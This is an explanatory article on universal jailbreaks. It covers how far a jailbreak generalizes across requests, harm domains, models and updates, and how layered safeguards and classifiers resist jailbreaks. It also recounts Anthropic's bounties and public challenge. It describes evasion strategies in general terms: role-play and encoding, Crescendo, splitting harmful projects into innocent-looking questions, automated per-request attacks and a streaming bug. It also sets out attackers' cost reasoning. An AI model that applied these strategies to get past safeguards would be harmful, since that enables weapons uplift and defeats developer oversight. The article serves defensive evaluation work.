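# Universal jailbreaks: how far a jailbreak generalizes across requests, harm domains, models and time

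## What a jailbreak is and the four ways it can generalize

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help its developer meant it to withhold. Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with things like nerve agents or ransomware, and they add further systems to detect such requests. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a role-play, some encode or translate it, some build up to it through a series of innocent-looking questions, and some attach a string of characters that looks meaningless to a human reader.

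Researchers call a jailbreak "universal" if it works widely, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. A universal jailbreak may work on many prohibited requests of one kind, or in several harm domains (classes of misuse with their own rules and safeguards, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks). It may also work on several models, or keep working after the developer updates the model. A jailbreak can have any one of these properties without the others.

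The distinction has had practical consequences. In June 2026, after learning of a possible jailbreak, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued in part that the technique was narrow and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

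### The layers a jailbreak has to defeat

Microsoft's threat-intelligence team defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail (cited in Kumari, *Explained*, Business Standard, November 2026). Current commercial models usually have several safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. The developer trains the model to decline prohibited requests, after earlier training has taught it to follow instructions and be useful. The two kinds of training conflict, and as Kumari points out, safety training may not cover every way a person can frame a request. Role-plays and encodings exploit that gap. If refusal training is the only safeguard, an attacker who gets around it has nothing else to get past.

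Safety classifiers make jailbreaking harder. These are separate, smaller AI systems that check the user's request and the model's output and block what looks harmful. The attacker needs a prompt that the classifier passes as harmless but the model still understands, and the model's answer must also pass the output check. Kumari reports Anthropic's own figures for one such system, Constitutional Classifiers. In tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model gives the prohibited help) fell from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals while it writes and can cut a response off partway.

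Developers can also set the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks a band of probably benign requests as a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the threshold then unlocks only material from this band. The margin also causes refusals for honest users, and Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added in June flags more harmless coding and debugging work than the previous one did.

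Monitoring can limit how many harmful answers an attacker gets after the first, but it can't prevent the first. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks that succeed. Access controls apply earlier, by restricting who can use a model at all. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

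A harmful exchange has to get through every layer that can block it. Refusal training covers all subjects, but classifiers often cover only one. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for instance, leave out fraud and scams, and separate classifiers handle some of the neighbouring topics. A technique that overcomes refusal training on every subject can therefore still fail in a domain where a good classifier also checks the exchange.

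Because the safeguards are layered, people can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a prompt-based jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. By the definition above, a prompt that overcomes refusal training has not jailbroken the system if the classifiers still stop the answer. Some outputs also look forbidden but don't count as jailbreaks. For example, extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) doesn't count, because Anthropic does not try to prevent it and publishes those prompts itself.

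### One notation for the four dimensions

Let S(J, q, m, t) equal 1 if technique J gets a harmful answer to request q on model m at time t, and 0 otherwise. The model m includes its classifiers, because an attacker faces both. Each kind of generality describes whether J still works when one thing varies and the rest stay fixed.

Request breadth is the share of prohibited requests within one harm domain on which J works. For a domain d with n requests in it,

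B(J, d, m, t) = (1/n) × Σ S(J, q, m, t), summed over the n requests q in d.

This is the attack success rate for that domain, and it depends on the list of requests used to calculate it. A list of forty near-identical questions about one toxin would make a narrow technique look broad.

Domain breadth compares B across domains. The simplest way to do this is to count the domains in which J clears a set bar. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, uses a bar of 75% and five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The count depends on how the domains are divided. Merging chemical with biological would lower the count for any jailbreak that works in both, even though the jailbreak itself would be the same.

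Model transfer varies the model, m. It describes how much of B carries over when an attacker finds a jailbreak, J, on one model and tries it on another.

Persistence, which varies t, is how long J keeps working as the developer updates the model and its safeguards. After the June report, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 but did not change the underlying model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

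Often m and t change together. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, Timm and colleagues found ten expert-built jailbreaks that cleared the 75% bar in biology. On its successor, Grok 4.5, they found none, although the other four domains had as many as before or more. When a successor replaces its predecessor in the same product, it seems more useful to treat it as an update that tests persistence than as a new model that tests transfer, because the attacker did not choose to switch. The counts in the other four domains do not show whether the same jailbreaks survived there.

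Treating S as 0 or 1 is a simplification, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports an experiment that sampled ten responses per prompt and scored each for harmfulness. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. S is therefore a probability, and how to convert it to 0 or 1 depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a prompt works 30% of the time and the tries are independent, ten tries give about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), though each try is also another chance to be detected by monitoring.

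### What counts as the same jailbreak

J is the hardest symbol in the notation to define. At one extreme, it is a fixed string that the attacker pastes unchanged next to every request. Anyone who has the string can use it, and a tester can measure its breadth exactly.

At the other extreme, J is a strategy. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, leads a model toward restricted content through a series of harmless-seeming questions. A person or another AI model must write different questions for every target. If such a strategy succeeds on 90 requests out of 100, that result depends partly on the skill of whoever wrote the questions, and a less skilled user might succeed on only 40. A strategy also looks more universal the more loosely it is described. For example, "keep rephrasing until it works" would do well on all four dimensions but give a defender no useful information.

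Timm and colleagues worked in between. They collected 67 building blocks, called primitives, and combined them. A combination with every remaining detail fixed is called a variant, and this is the unit they ran and scored. The request changes from test to test, while the variant's techniques and settings stay the same. Even with restrictions on which primitives could be combined, more than 100 million variants were possible.

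They mostly did not copy published jailbreaks word for word. They reasoned that developers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, but that the mechanism behind a prompt should still work once someone rebuilds it in fresh wording. This was a plausible assumption behind the design of their test, not a result of it. If it holds, a patch may set S to 0 for one wording while the same idea keeps producing new wordings that score 1, so "the jailbreak no longer works" may be true only of the exact prompt.

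### Three techniques with the same success rate

Suppose a test covers two models, M1 and M2, and two harm domains, biology and cyber, with four requests in each domain. Sending every request to both models gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 results per technique, each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. Technique A succeeds on every request on M1 and none on M2. Technique B succeeds on every biology request on both models and on no cyber requests. Technique C succeeds on half the requests in each domain on each model.

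| Technique | M1, biology | M1, cyber | M2, biology | M2, cyber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 |

All three have an attack success rate of 50%. Nobody planning an attack would think them equal.

With A, anyone who can use M1 gets whatever they want in either domain. B is useless to a hacker, but a person who wants a biological weapon can get all four answers from either company's model. C gives each of them only some of the answers they want. Suppose a project depends on two particular biology requests. A gets both answered on M1, and B gets both answered on either model. On a single model, C works for only two of the four biology requests, so it covers just one of the six possible pairs and cannot supply a project that needs all four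 answers.

The table doesn't show whether C works on the same half of the requests on both models. If it does, adding M2 gains the attacker nothing. If it works on opposite halves, an attacker who uses both models can get all eight requests answered, as many as with A and twice as many as with B.

If the developer of M1 ships an update that blocks A but doesn't affect B or C, A's total drops from 8 to 0, because all of its successes were on M1. B and C stay at 8.

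Suppose instead that the update blocks all three techniques on M1. B and C then still work in four cells each, or 25%. C's four cells cover half the requests in each domain. B's cover every biology request on M2, so a user of B can change provider and still use it for all of them.

### Where the word "universal" comes from

The term "universal" comes from earlier research on adversarial examples for image classifiers, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Attackers used to compute a separate alteration for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one alteration could work for nearly all images. They looked for a single vector v, small enough that people would barely see it, such that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images, where k(x) is the label the classifier gives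 to image x.

The method went through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current v didn't change the network's label for a picture, it added the smallest further change that did, then trimmed v back to the size limit. It repeated this until v changed the labels of enough pictures in the set. On 50,000 images not used to build v, the version that capped the change to each pixel value changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network.

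"Universal" here describes a perturbation that works across many images, just as request breadth describes a jailbreak that works across many requests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished this from earlier findings that perturbations could transfer between models, then tested transfer as well. The perturbation they computed on the VGG-19 network fooled that network 77.8% of the time and each of five others at least 53% of the time. The one they computed on CaffeNet fooled CaffeNet 93.3% of the time but two of the other networks 39.9% of the time. They still called their perturbations "doubly universal" to some extent, across images and across networks, so the word covered two properties whose measured rates could differ by more than 50 percentage points.

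They also retrained a network on perturbed images and computed a new perturbation against it, which fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7% before retraining. This shows how easily an attacker can find a replacement, but it doesn't measure persistence, because the test didn't use the old perturbation.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short sequences of words or characters that push a language model toward a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, their triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where it does. On examples where the sentences contradicted each other, the average loss was only about 8 to 19 points, so the triggers did not work on every input.

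Their argument for caring about universality is still the clearest explanation of why a fixed string is dangerous. The attacker needs no access to the target model during the attack and can give the string to people with no skill. They presented transfer to other models as an additional advantage, but their results show that universality and transfer are only loosely related. A trigger for "who" questions in a reading test worked 48.3% of the time on the model they had built it against and 4.2% on a version that represented words differently. A trigger for "why" questions worked more often on that second version (49.7%) than on the original (31.6%).

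There has never been a principled threshold for how often an attack must succeed to be called universal. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats universality as a requirement that the attack not depend on the input, and adds that no natural cutoff in the success rate separates universal perturbations from ordinary ones. The 75% threshold in the FAR.AI tests is a reasonable convention.

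With chat models, the "input" became a prohibited request and the "error" became a helpful answer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) traces a direct line from the image perturbations to a suffix that an attacker can add to any harmful question the model would normally refuse. It treats transfer to other models as a separate property. Zou and colleagues, who published the best-known suffix attack in 2023, claimed both properties for it and used the words "universal" and "transferable" in their title.

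Sources use different terms for how far a jailbreak generalizes, and they measure different things. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), applies "universal" to reusable attacks that generalize across "prompts, tasks, or inputs". It includes a method that transforms each harmful input afresh, which is closer to a strategy than to a fixed string. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks uses "universality" for the number of distinct offensive tasks on which a technique works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rates something similar as "capability scope", and according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives the top mark to jailbreaks that reach two unrelated categories of cyber work. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme for jailbreak reports, gives separate ratings for how many models and vendors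 a jailbreak affects and how easily an attacker can point it at a new subject.

The three techniques from the 16-cell example rank differently under these conventions. By the standard that Timm and colleagues use, A is universal on M1, B is universal in biology on both models, and C is not universal anywhere. By 0DIN's count of affected models, B and C tie and A comes last. The Forum's scale covers only cyber misuse, so it would not apply to B, which works only in biology.

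## The view that breadth across one domain's requests matters most

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a person without training in biology would need help with most of them. People who think request breadth matters most argue that a jailbreak that gets only one answer out of a model leaves its user stuck at the next step, while one that works on nearly every request in the domain lets the user keep asking until the project is done.

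Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out this view in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They built the Anthropic classifiers of that name specifically to stop universal jailbreaks, by which they mean prompting approaches, possibly automated, that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. An attacker with such a jailbreak has the equivalent of a model with no safeguards in that domain.

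Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that red-teams AI companies' safeguards, makes a similar distinction. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work, he contrasts a one-off toxic remark with a recipe that an attacker can keep using to get harmful and accurate information.

### Why a non-expert needs many answers

Sharma and colleagues name three conditions for giving a non-expert significant uplift. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert usually can't tell a correct scientific claim from a wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions in a project. The help must also be detailed and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a technical procedure. A narrow jailbreak may produce a reliable, detailed answer to one request, but it leaves the project's other questions unanswered.

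This picture of weapons projects comes from people who work in biosecurity. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, the processes demand a lot of knowledge and skill, tend to fail, and often have one or more bottleneck steps. The specialists Anthropic consulted thought AI models could contribute mostly through repeated interactions over a long period. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives a rough estimate for biological weapons of dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. The company withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging anyone, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

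The tendency of steps to fail adds to the case for breadth. When a step goes wrong, the person has a new question that nobody anticipated, and a universal jailbreak will probably work on it, while a jailbreak written for the original question may not.

An attacker can use a universal jailbreak that someone else found. Anthropic considers this the most likely route to misuse, with a person using a publicly known jailbreak to get persistent help with a weapon. The company notes that many such jailbreaks already work on models without classifiers. A collection of 20 narrow jailbreaks would be much less useful to strangers, because it would only help someone whose project raised the same 20 questions.

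Anthropic chose its defensive targets accordingly. When it announced the Claude Opus 4 safeguards, it said they were not intended to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold isolated, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

### The cost of 20 answers

If a project needs N answers and each separate jailbreak takes h hours to write, a universal jailbreak that takes H hours to find saves time whenever H < Nh. For a project that needs 20 answers, the universal jailbreak can take almost 20 times as long to find as a narrow one and still save time.

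*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some real values for H. Against an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, red teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on every test question, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Against a version that reads the request and the answer together, they found one, after 100 hours. For a project that needs 20 answers, a universal jailbreak that takes 27 hours to find saves time if each narrow one would take more than 1.35 hours (27 ÷ 20). If the universal jailbreak takes 100 hours, that threshold rises to five hours.

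The 27-hour average covers only people who found a universal jailbreak, so someone starting a search should expect to spend longer. Red teamers sent the older system 695,000 queries in all, or about 174,000 for each universal jailbreak they found.

A jailbreak can be worth finding even if it doesn't work on every request. If it works on a share B of the 20 requests, the attacker can write narrow jailbreaks for the rest, for a total effort of H + 20(1 − B)h. This is less than 20h when H < 20Bh. At the 75% bar from the FAR.AI tests, five requests would be left over, probably the hardest five. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, more than 30 of the submitted jailbreaks got an answer to the easiest question and only four got an answer to the hardest, so using one value of h for every request is a considerable simplification.

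### The chance of getting all 20

The attacker also needs the technique to keep working. Suppose it works on each request with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the attacker can't retry. The chance that all 20 requests succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a jailbreak with a 90% attack success rate would usually leave gaps in a long project. At 0.99 per request the chance is about 82%, and at 0.75 it is about 0.3%. To have an even chance of completing the set, the attacker needs a technique that works about 96.6% of the time.

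Sharma and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation. In their model, a step in the project succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets an answer as detailed as an unsafeguarded model would give, and 50% of the time if the answer has half the detail. Based on their most successful red teamer, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The average chance of success per step then falls from 95% to 77% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). Multiplying these averages over different numbers of steps gives the following chances of completing the project:

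| Steps | Without safeguards | With classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 1.5-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps in their simulation. They call the model illustrative and list its simplifications, but it clearly shows that the classifiers' effect depends heavily on the number of steps. The classifiers barely hinder someone with two steps to complete and nearly rule out success for someone with 50.

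Both calculations assume that the attacker needs every answer, gets one try at each, and learns nothing about one request from how another went. Changing these assumptions can greatly raise or lower the result.

Retries greatly improve the attacker's chances. With two independent tries per request, a technique that works 90% of the time succeeds on 99% of requests, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 12% to 82%. With three tries, it rises to 98%. Even a technique that works half the time has about an 85% chance of completing all 20 if the attacker makes up to seven tries at each request. If the attacker can recognize a failure and retry without penalty, the requirement to complete all 20 is no longer much of an obstacle.

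Wrong answers are harder for an attacker to recognize than refusals, because they may look exactly like right ones to someone who doesn't know the subject. Even if retries eventually overcome every refusal, an attacker who can't detect errors has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 answers right when each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

This matters because jailbreaks can make models worse at answering. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would score about 25%. These percentages shouldn't be put straight into the formula, because the test questions are deliberately hard and even without a jailbreak the model would rarely get 20 in a row right. But a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and leaves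 the model little better than guessing isn't much use to a novice. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which gives a lower score for capability gain if an attacker needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad ones.

The assumption that answers can't be checked is probably too strict for a project lasting months. A person whose experiment fails learns that something was wrong, but loses time and materials. Sharma and colleagues accept that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

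Correlation between requests can raise or lower the chance of completing the whole set, even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a technique works on all 20 requests 90% of the time and on none of them otherwise. Its average success rate is 90%, and its chance of completing the set is also 90%, compared with 12% if each request succeeded independently. If it instead always works on 18 particular requests and never on the other two, the average is still 90%, but the chance of completing the set is zero, however often the attacker retries. To tell these cases apart, testers have to publish results for each request as well as the average.

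### An expert may lack only one or two answers

A trained microbiologist doesn't need 20 answers from a chatbot. If two are enough, a universal jailbreak is worthwhile only when H < 2h. Even a technique that works 90% of the time gets both answers 81% of the time. The expert can also check the answers, so retries are more useful to them than to a novice.

People who hold the many-answers view mostly reply that they are worried about non-experts rather than experts. Sharma and colleagues write about non-experts, and Anthropic's threshold for these safeguards concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. These people far outnumber weapons experts, and a model that answers everything would change what they can do by much more. The answer an expert is missing is also likely to be difficult, and the model may get it wrong, especially if the jailbreak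 has degraded the model's abilities.

Anthropic's risk report treats expert-backed teams that use a model to help develop novel weapons as a separate threat. The model would act like a team of world-class specialists, helping with hypotheses, design and repeated revision. This collaboration would again be long, so breadth would matter to these teams too. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such teams substantial help, but that judgment doesn't cover the models it has released since.

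None of this resolves the objection about an expert with a single gap. The two-step row in the table shows that the many-answers argument is weak in that case, and some kinds of misuse only ever need one output. Anthropic's cyber scale allows for this, since a sufficiently severe output can raise a jailbreak's rating even if the technique is narrow. The objection therefore limits the view to people who need a lot of help, which is how Sharma and colleagues already framed it.

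### A project can be split into harmless-looking requests

An attacker might avoid asking any question that looks harmful. Some red teamers in Sharma and colleagues' tests broke harmful tasks into innocent-seeming parts, and rewording harmful questions as harmless ones was one of the two main strategies behind the most successful submissions. An attacker who can collect everything they need this way doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

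The most convincing reply is that splitting a project takes expertise. Somebody has to know which parts matter, ask about each one, notice what is missing and put the answers together. A person who could do all of that would need much less help. Splitting also increases the number of correct answers the attacker needs. If each of 20 requests becomes three, the attacker needs 60, and at 99% each the chance of getting them all is about 55%, compared with 82% for the original 20.

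The answers may also lose the details that made them dangerous. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring outputs in their tests were substantially less helpful than an unsafeguarded model's, partly because long, technical text could earn points without being aimed at the harmful task. They were judging attacks on their own system, so their view warrants some caution.

Classifiers can catch some of these attempts. Cunningham and colleagues found that when an attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request through a longer text, the exchange often becomes recognizable once the model starts to respond, because the response reassembles them. That doesn't help if each question is innocent by itself and the attacker assembles the answers elsewhere. In its risk report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker could get significant uplift from seemingly benign questions, citing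 classifiers it designed to limit such tactics. A test in which novices tried to complete a realistic project this way would be better evidence.

The expertise reply will also get weaker if software becomes good at splitting harmful requests into harmless-looking ones. A novice with a program that could do this reliably for any harmful request would not need to understand the project.

### Software can write a new jailbreak for each request

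The argument about effort assumes that narrow jailbreaks take a lot of work to develop. If a program can write a new one for each request in a few minutes, h drops close to zero and 20h may well be less than H. Some red teamers in Sharma and colleagues' tests already used other language models to help develop attacks.

Sharma and colleagues' definition covers this case because it includes automated approaches. A program that reliably gets an answer to nearly any request in the domain counts as a universal jailbreak under it, even if the program never uses the same prompt twice. H is then the cost of building or obtaining the program, and each request adds a small running cost c, for a total of H + 20c.

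This fits the reason for worrying about breadth, though it may look like winning the argument by definition. A novice with such a program can get help with the whole project. The number of prompts involved makes no difference to the novice, but it matters to the developer, who can't stop the program by blocking a single prompt.

Automation also makes fixed universal jailbreaks cheaper. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one by trying random combinations of known techniques costs about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, someone who needs 20 answers would save money by using a separate narrow jailbreak for each only if each jailbreak cost less than $2.90 on Grok or $13.90 on Gemini. On Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither 1,000 random combinations nor 500 expert-guided ones produced a universal jailbreak. But Timm and colleagues didn't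 include programs that adapt an attack to the target's responses, so their results can't be used to estimate how cheaply such a program could produce narrow jailbreaks, or whether it would succeed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Expert attackers have done better against strong defenses. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty program, no one found a universal jailbreak for one of the newer classifier systems they tested, but experts outside the program found some with automated tools and substantial effort. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours (CNAS, 2026). If a universal jailbreak takes six hours, an attacker who needs 20 answers would save time by writing a narrow jailbreak for each one only if each took less than 18 minutes. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer,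 Weinbaum and colleagues show how a developer could use estimates of attackers' effort to argue that a model's overall risk is low.

An attacker who searches for a new jailbreak for every request also risks detection, because each search gives the developer more chances to notice. Red teamers testing the older classifiers sent about 53,000 queries for every serious vulnerability they found. A working universal jailbreak lets an attacker skip these repeated searches. How much the risk of detection deters attackers depends on the monitoring. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had put less emphasis on offline monitoring for biological and chemical misuse because the results weren't actionable enough, although it later introduced the 30-day data retention for Fable 5.

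### What evidence would weaken the view

The argument depends on how many answers a non-expert needs, and the evidence that the number is high is mainly expert judgment. A trial in Anthropic's risk report offers indirect evidence. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but no Claude model scored 25% on average, and those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. All participants still made critical errors.

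Both sides could cite this result. Two days of unrestricted help did not produce a sound plan, which fits the idea that novices need longer support, but it did improve the plans a great deal. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could gain meaningful uplift by building a detailed plan in one session and then carrying it out alone. It expects sustained help to be far more useful, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if that expectation proved wrong. Even a single session could involve dozens of questions, so the attacker might still need a universal jailbreak, though it would only have to work for an afternoon.

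Researchers could better test the many-answers argument by giving one group of novices three unrestricted answers, another group 20, and a third as many as they wanted, then comparing how far each group got on a safe stand-in for a weapons project. If three answers brought most of the benefit, the argument would be much weaker. A documented case of someone making serious progress toward a weapon with a few answers from a narrow jailbreak would weaken it similarly. Anthropic lists the length of access needed for uplift among the things that could make it revise its threat model.

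The argument about attackers' time could be wrong even if novices do need 20 answers. To test it, researchers would have to measure how long it takes to find a narrow jailbreak (h) and a universal one (H) on the same system. If each narrow jailbreak took ten minutes, an attacker could write all 20 in three hours and twenty minutes, and would have no reason to spend 100 hours looking for a universal one.

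## How developers and evaluators have tested for universal jailbreaks

Anyone who tests for universal jailbreaks needs a list of prohibited requests, a rule for how many of them the jailbreak must get the model to answer and in how much detail, and a rule for how much the attacker may change the technique between requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and their rules differ enough that a jailbreak could qualify for one company's prize but not the other's.

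### Anthropic's 2025 bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of the Constitutional Classifiers with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and about 183 actively took part. Everyone received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, along with a description of how the safeguards worked. They had to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in total.

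Sharma and colleagues compared each submitted answer with answers from a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. A language model turned the helpful-only answers into a rubric of key information, and another scored each submitted answer against it. An answer passed if it earned at least half the helpful-only model's average score.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required answers to match the helpful-only model's level of detail. By that standard, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

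One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but it depended on a bug that let up to 128 tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of a word) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the fault was in the deployment and not in the classifiers. That makes sense if the aim is to evaluate classifiers, but an attacker who found such a bug in a commercial product would still have a universal jailbreak. When Cunningham and colleagues tested later versions, they also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks.

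Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for the bounty is conservative. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

The bounty helped attackers by letting them, for most of the program, submit a jailbreak, learn which of its answers had passed, and try again. A real attacker without scientific training would not get this feedback. But participants got paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for more powerful jailbreaks.

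The main limitation of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial chatbot. The bounty showed that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, but it left open whether they can do so without refusing too many requests from honest users.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests of this version, attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%. That result doesn't apply to the earlier system, which 183 people spent two months attacking.

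The test used ten questions about chemical weapons. Software combined published jailbreaking techniques, attacks from Anthropic's internal red teaming, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. They also tested the classifiers on 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations missing from the training data, and the classifiers performed well on these too.

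The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was lower than in the bounty. An answer counted if it covered at least 25% of the topics in the helpful-only model's answers, including at least two distinct harmful ones, and a language-model grader confirmed that it answered the original question. A lower threshold counts more attacks as successful, so the 4.4% figure, if anything, overstates how often attacks got past the classifiers.

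An average like this can't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. Suppose the 10,000 prompts consisted of 1,000 techniques, each tried on ten questions. A technique that got all ten answered would add only 0.1 percentage points to the attack success rate. Sharma and colleagues checked for this separately and found that no single transformation got all ten questions answered.

The average also depends heavily on which prompts are included. When Sharma and colleagues reran a random sample of prompts from the bounty on a model with refusal training but no classifiers, the attack success rate was about 14%, compared with 86% in the automated test. With both classifiers on, the rate for the bounty prompts was 0.5%. Even a helpful-only model gave passing answers to about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The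 two tests also used different questions and pass marks, so the 14% and 86% figures are not directly comparable.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a system with the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Claude graded the answers by checking how much detail they shared with the output of an internal model without safeguards. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

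The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying to jailbreak the system. None passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because it needed nontrivial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when he fed the model parts of the answer. Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks didn't meet the contest's criteria for universality. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 altogether.

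All four ended up with eight detailed answers, so an attacker who needed only those answers would have done equally well with any of their methods. Ismailov and Asanova's jailbreak would probably also work on a ninth question, while the others might need hours more work. Anthropic assessed how well each jailbreak generalized by looking at how much the entrants had to change their prompts. Testing each jailbreak on questions its author had never seen would have been more direct.

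Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader made some mistakes, mainly by refusing to grade, but Anthropic found that a rerun would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

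Accounts of these two events are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty program found one universal jailbreak. But the company's 2025 announcement places that jailbreak in the public challenge, and the HackerOne bounty produced none.

### The next-generation classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four systems, using eight CBRN questions and again requiring half the detail. A universal jailbreak had to get all eight questions answered. They also added a lesser category, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that got more than five answered. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns.

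The first system was their version of the 2025 design, which checks requests and answers separately. The second used a single "exchange classifier" that checks them together. The third had two stages: a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The fourth, the production version, also had two stages, but the first was a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the protected model's internal activations.

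| System | Model protected | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

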